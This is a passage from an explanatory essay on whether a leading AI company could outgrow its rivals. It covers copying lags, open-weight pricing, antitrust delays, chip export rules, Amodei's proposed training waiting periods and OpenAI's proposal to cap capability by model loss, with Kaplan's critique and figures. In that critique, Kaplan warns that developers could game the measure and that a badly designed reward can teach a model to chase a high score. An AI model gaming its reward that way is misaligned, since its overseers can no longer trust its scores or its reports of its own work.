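| 3.6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times |
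| Half a month | 64 times | about 4,100 times |

Time horizons currently double every 3.6 months, so a lag of three to six months gives the leader a modest advantage. That advantage would become enormous if growth sped up and copying didn't. If rivals have AI of similar ability, copying should speed up too, because they can start from a working product rather than invent it. If only the leader has such AI, people elsewhere might still need months to take a product apart and work out how to make it, and it could be obsolete before they finished.

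These lags would leave Davidson's company little time to grow. To go from $1 trillion to $400 trillion of capital in 93 days, it would have to double its capital every 11 days, or every 25 days with a seven-month lead. A single company's nearest rival is also likely to be another closed developer, and several American developers rank between Anthropic and the best Chinese developer on the index that Tom's Hardware cites.

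Copying can also reduce the profits that a leader reinvests. Any cloud company can sell access to an open-weight model. Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* cites a DeepSeek model that costs $0.28 per million tokens from its maker and $0.18 from the cheapest other supplier. So far, though, a lead of a few months has been worth a lot. Tom's Hardware reports Linux Foundation figures showing that closed developers took 96% of spending on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, between May and September 2025. Downloadable weights are also of limited use to most people, since Mozilla's recommended set-up for Kimi K3 has at least 64 AI chips.

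### Courts and governments

Antitrust law could stop a company from growing even if no rival could. Breaking a company into two equal parts undoes one doubling, and both parts can keep growing as competitors. But courts are slow. The US government sued Standard Oil in 1906, and the Supreme Court didn't uphold its break-up until 1911. A company that doubled annually would grow 32-fold in five years. One that doubled monthly would complete the nine doublings in Davidson's example in nine months, before most trials begin.

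Davidson expects such a company to lobby hard, fight antitrust cases and try to make the government dependent on its services. He also thinks the government would have strong national security reasons to step in. Factories make the company more vulnerable to government action, since a government can stop construction or seize a site much more easily than it can recall software already distributed.

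Governments can also help a leader by holding back its followers. The US restricts China's access to advanced chips and has recently tightened the rules on renting them elsewhere in Asia. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu has delayed releases as a result. It adds that these rules, together with better defences against distillation (training a model on another model's output), could widen China's lag to nine months.

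Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law to slow the leaders down as well. According to UA.News, he announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Six weeks is nearly half the lag that Raschka measured. He proposed that regulators should be able to ban dangerous models and companies should wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor.

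A waiting period like this would limit the software feedback loop to between four and six rounds a year. If each round doubled software efficiency, the law would prevent the doublings from continually getting faster, but efficiency could still grow exponentially for a long time, at 16- to 64-fold a year.

UA.News points out that an agreement between competing companies to slow down could count as a cartel, and that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal.

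### Agreed limits on capability

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed such an agreement in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's announcement. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise as safety methods and people's abilities improved, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

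They suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text before developers train it for particular tasks, with lower scores being better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reports that the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. He argues that the loss has tracked new abilities better than tests that soon become too easy for models.

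Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but thinks loss alone would be a poor limit because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error to solve problems and carry out tasks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these figures from his reply, with each model's score on an index of general capability.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
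|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warns that developers could game the measure, and that limiting only the first stage of training would push them towards more reinforcement learning. There, a badly designed reward can teach a model to seek a high score. He would combine several checks, including capability tests on finished models, external auditors working inside companies and a delay before companies use new models internally.

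His objection to using loss alone seems right, because a company held to a fixed loss could still make its models much more capable, as OpenAI did between GPT-4o and o3. Even a cap based on a perfect measure of capability would limit only what each copy can do. The company could still grow by running more copies and selling more of their work until chips or customers ran out.

An agreed limit would make it harder for one company to pull away, because competitors could catch up while the leader waited. It could also let a developer that hadn't signed take the lead. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months behind the leading models, so a pause much longer than that might give its developer time to overtake them. But Chinese developers could slow down too if part of their progress comes from training on the leaders' newest models.
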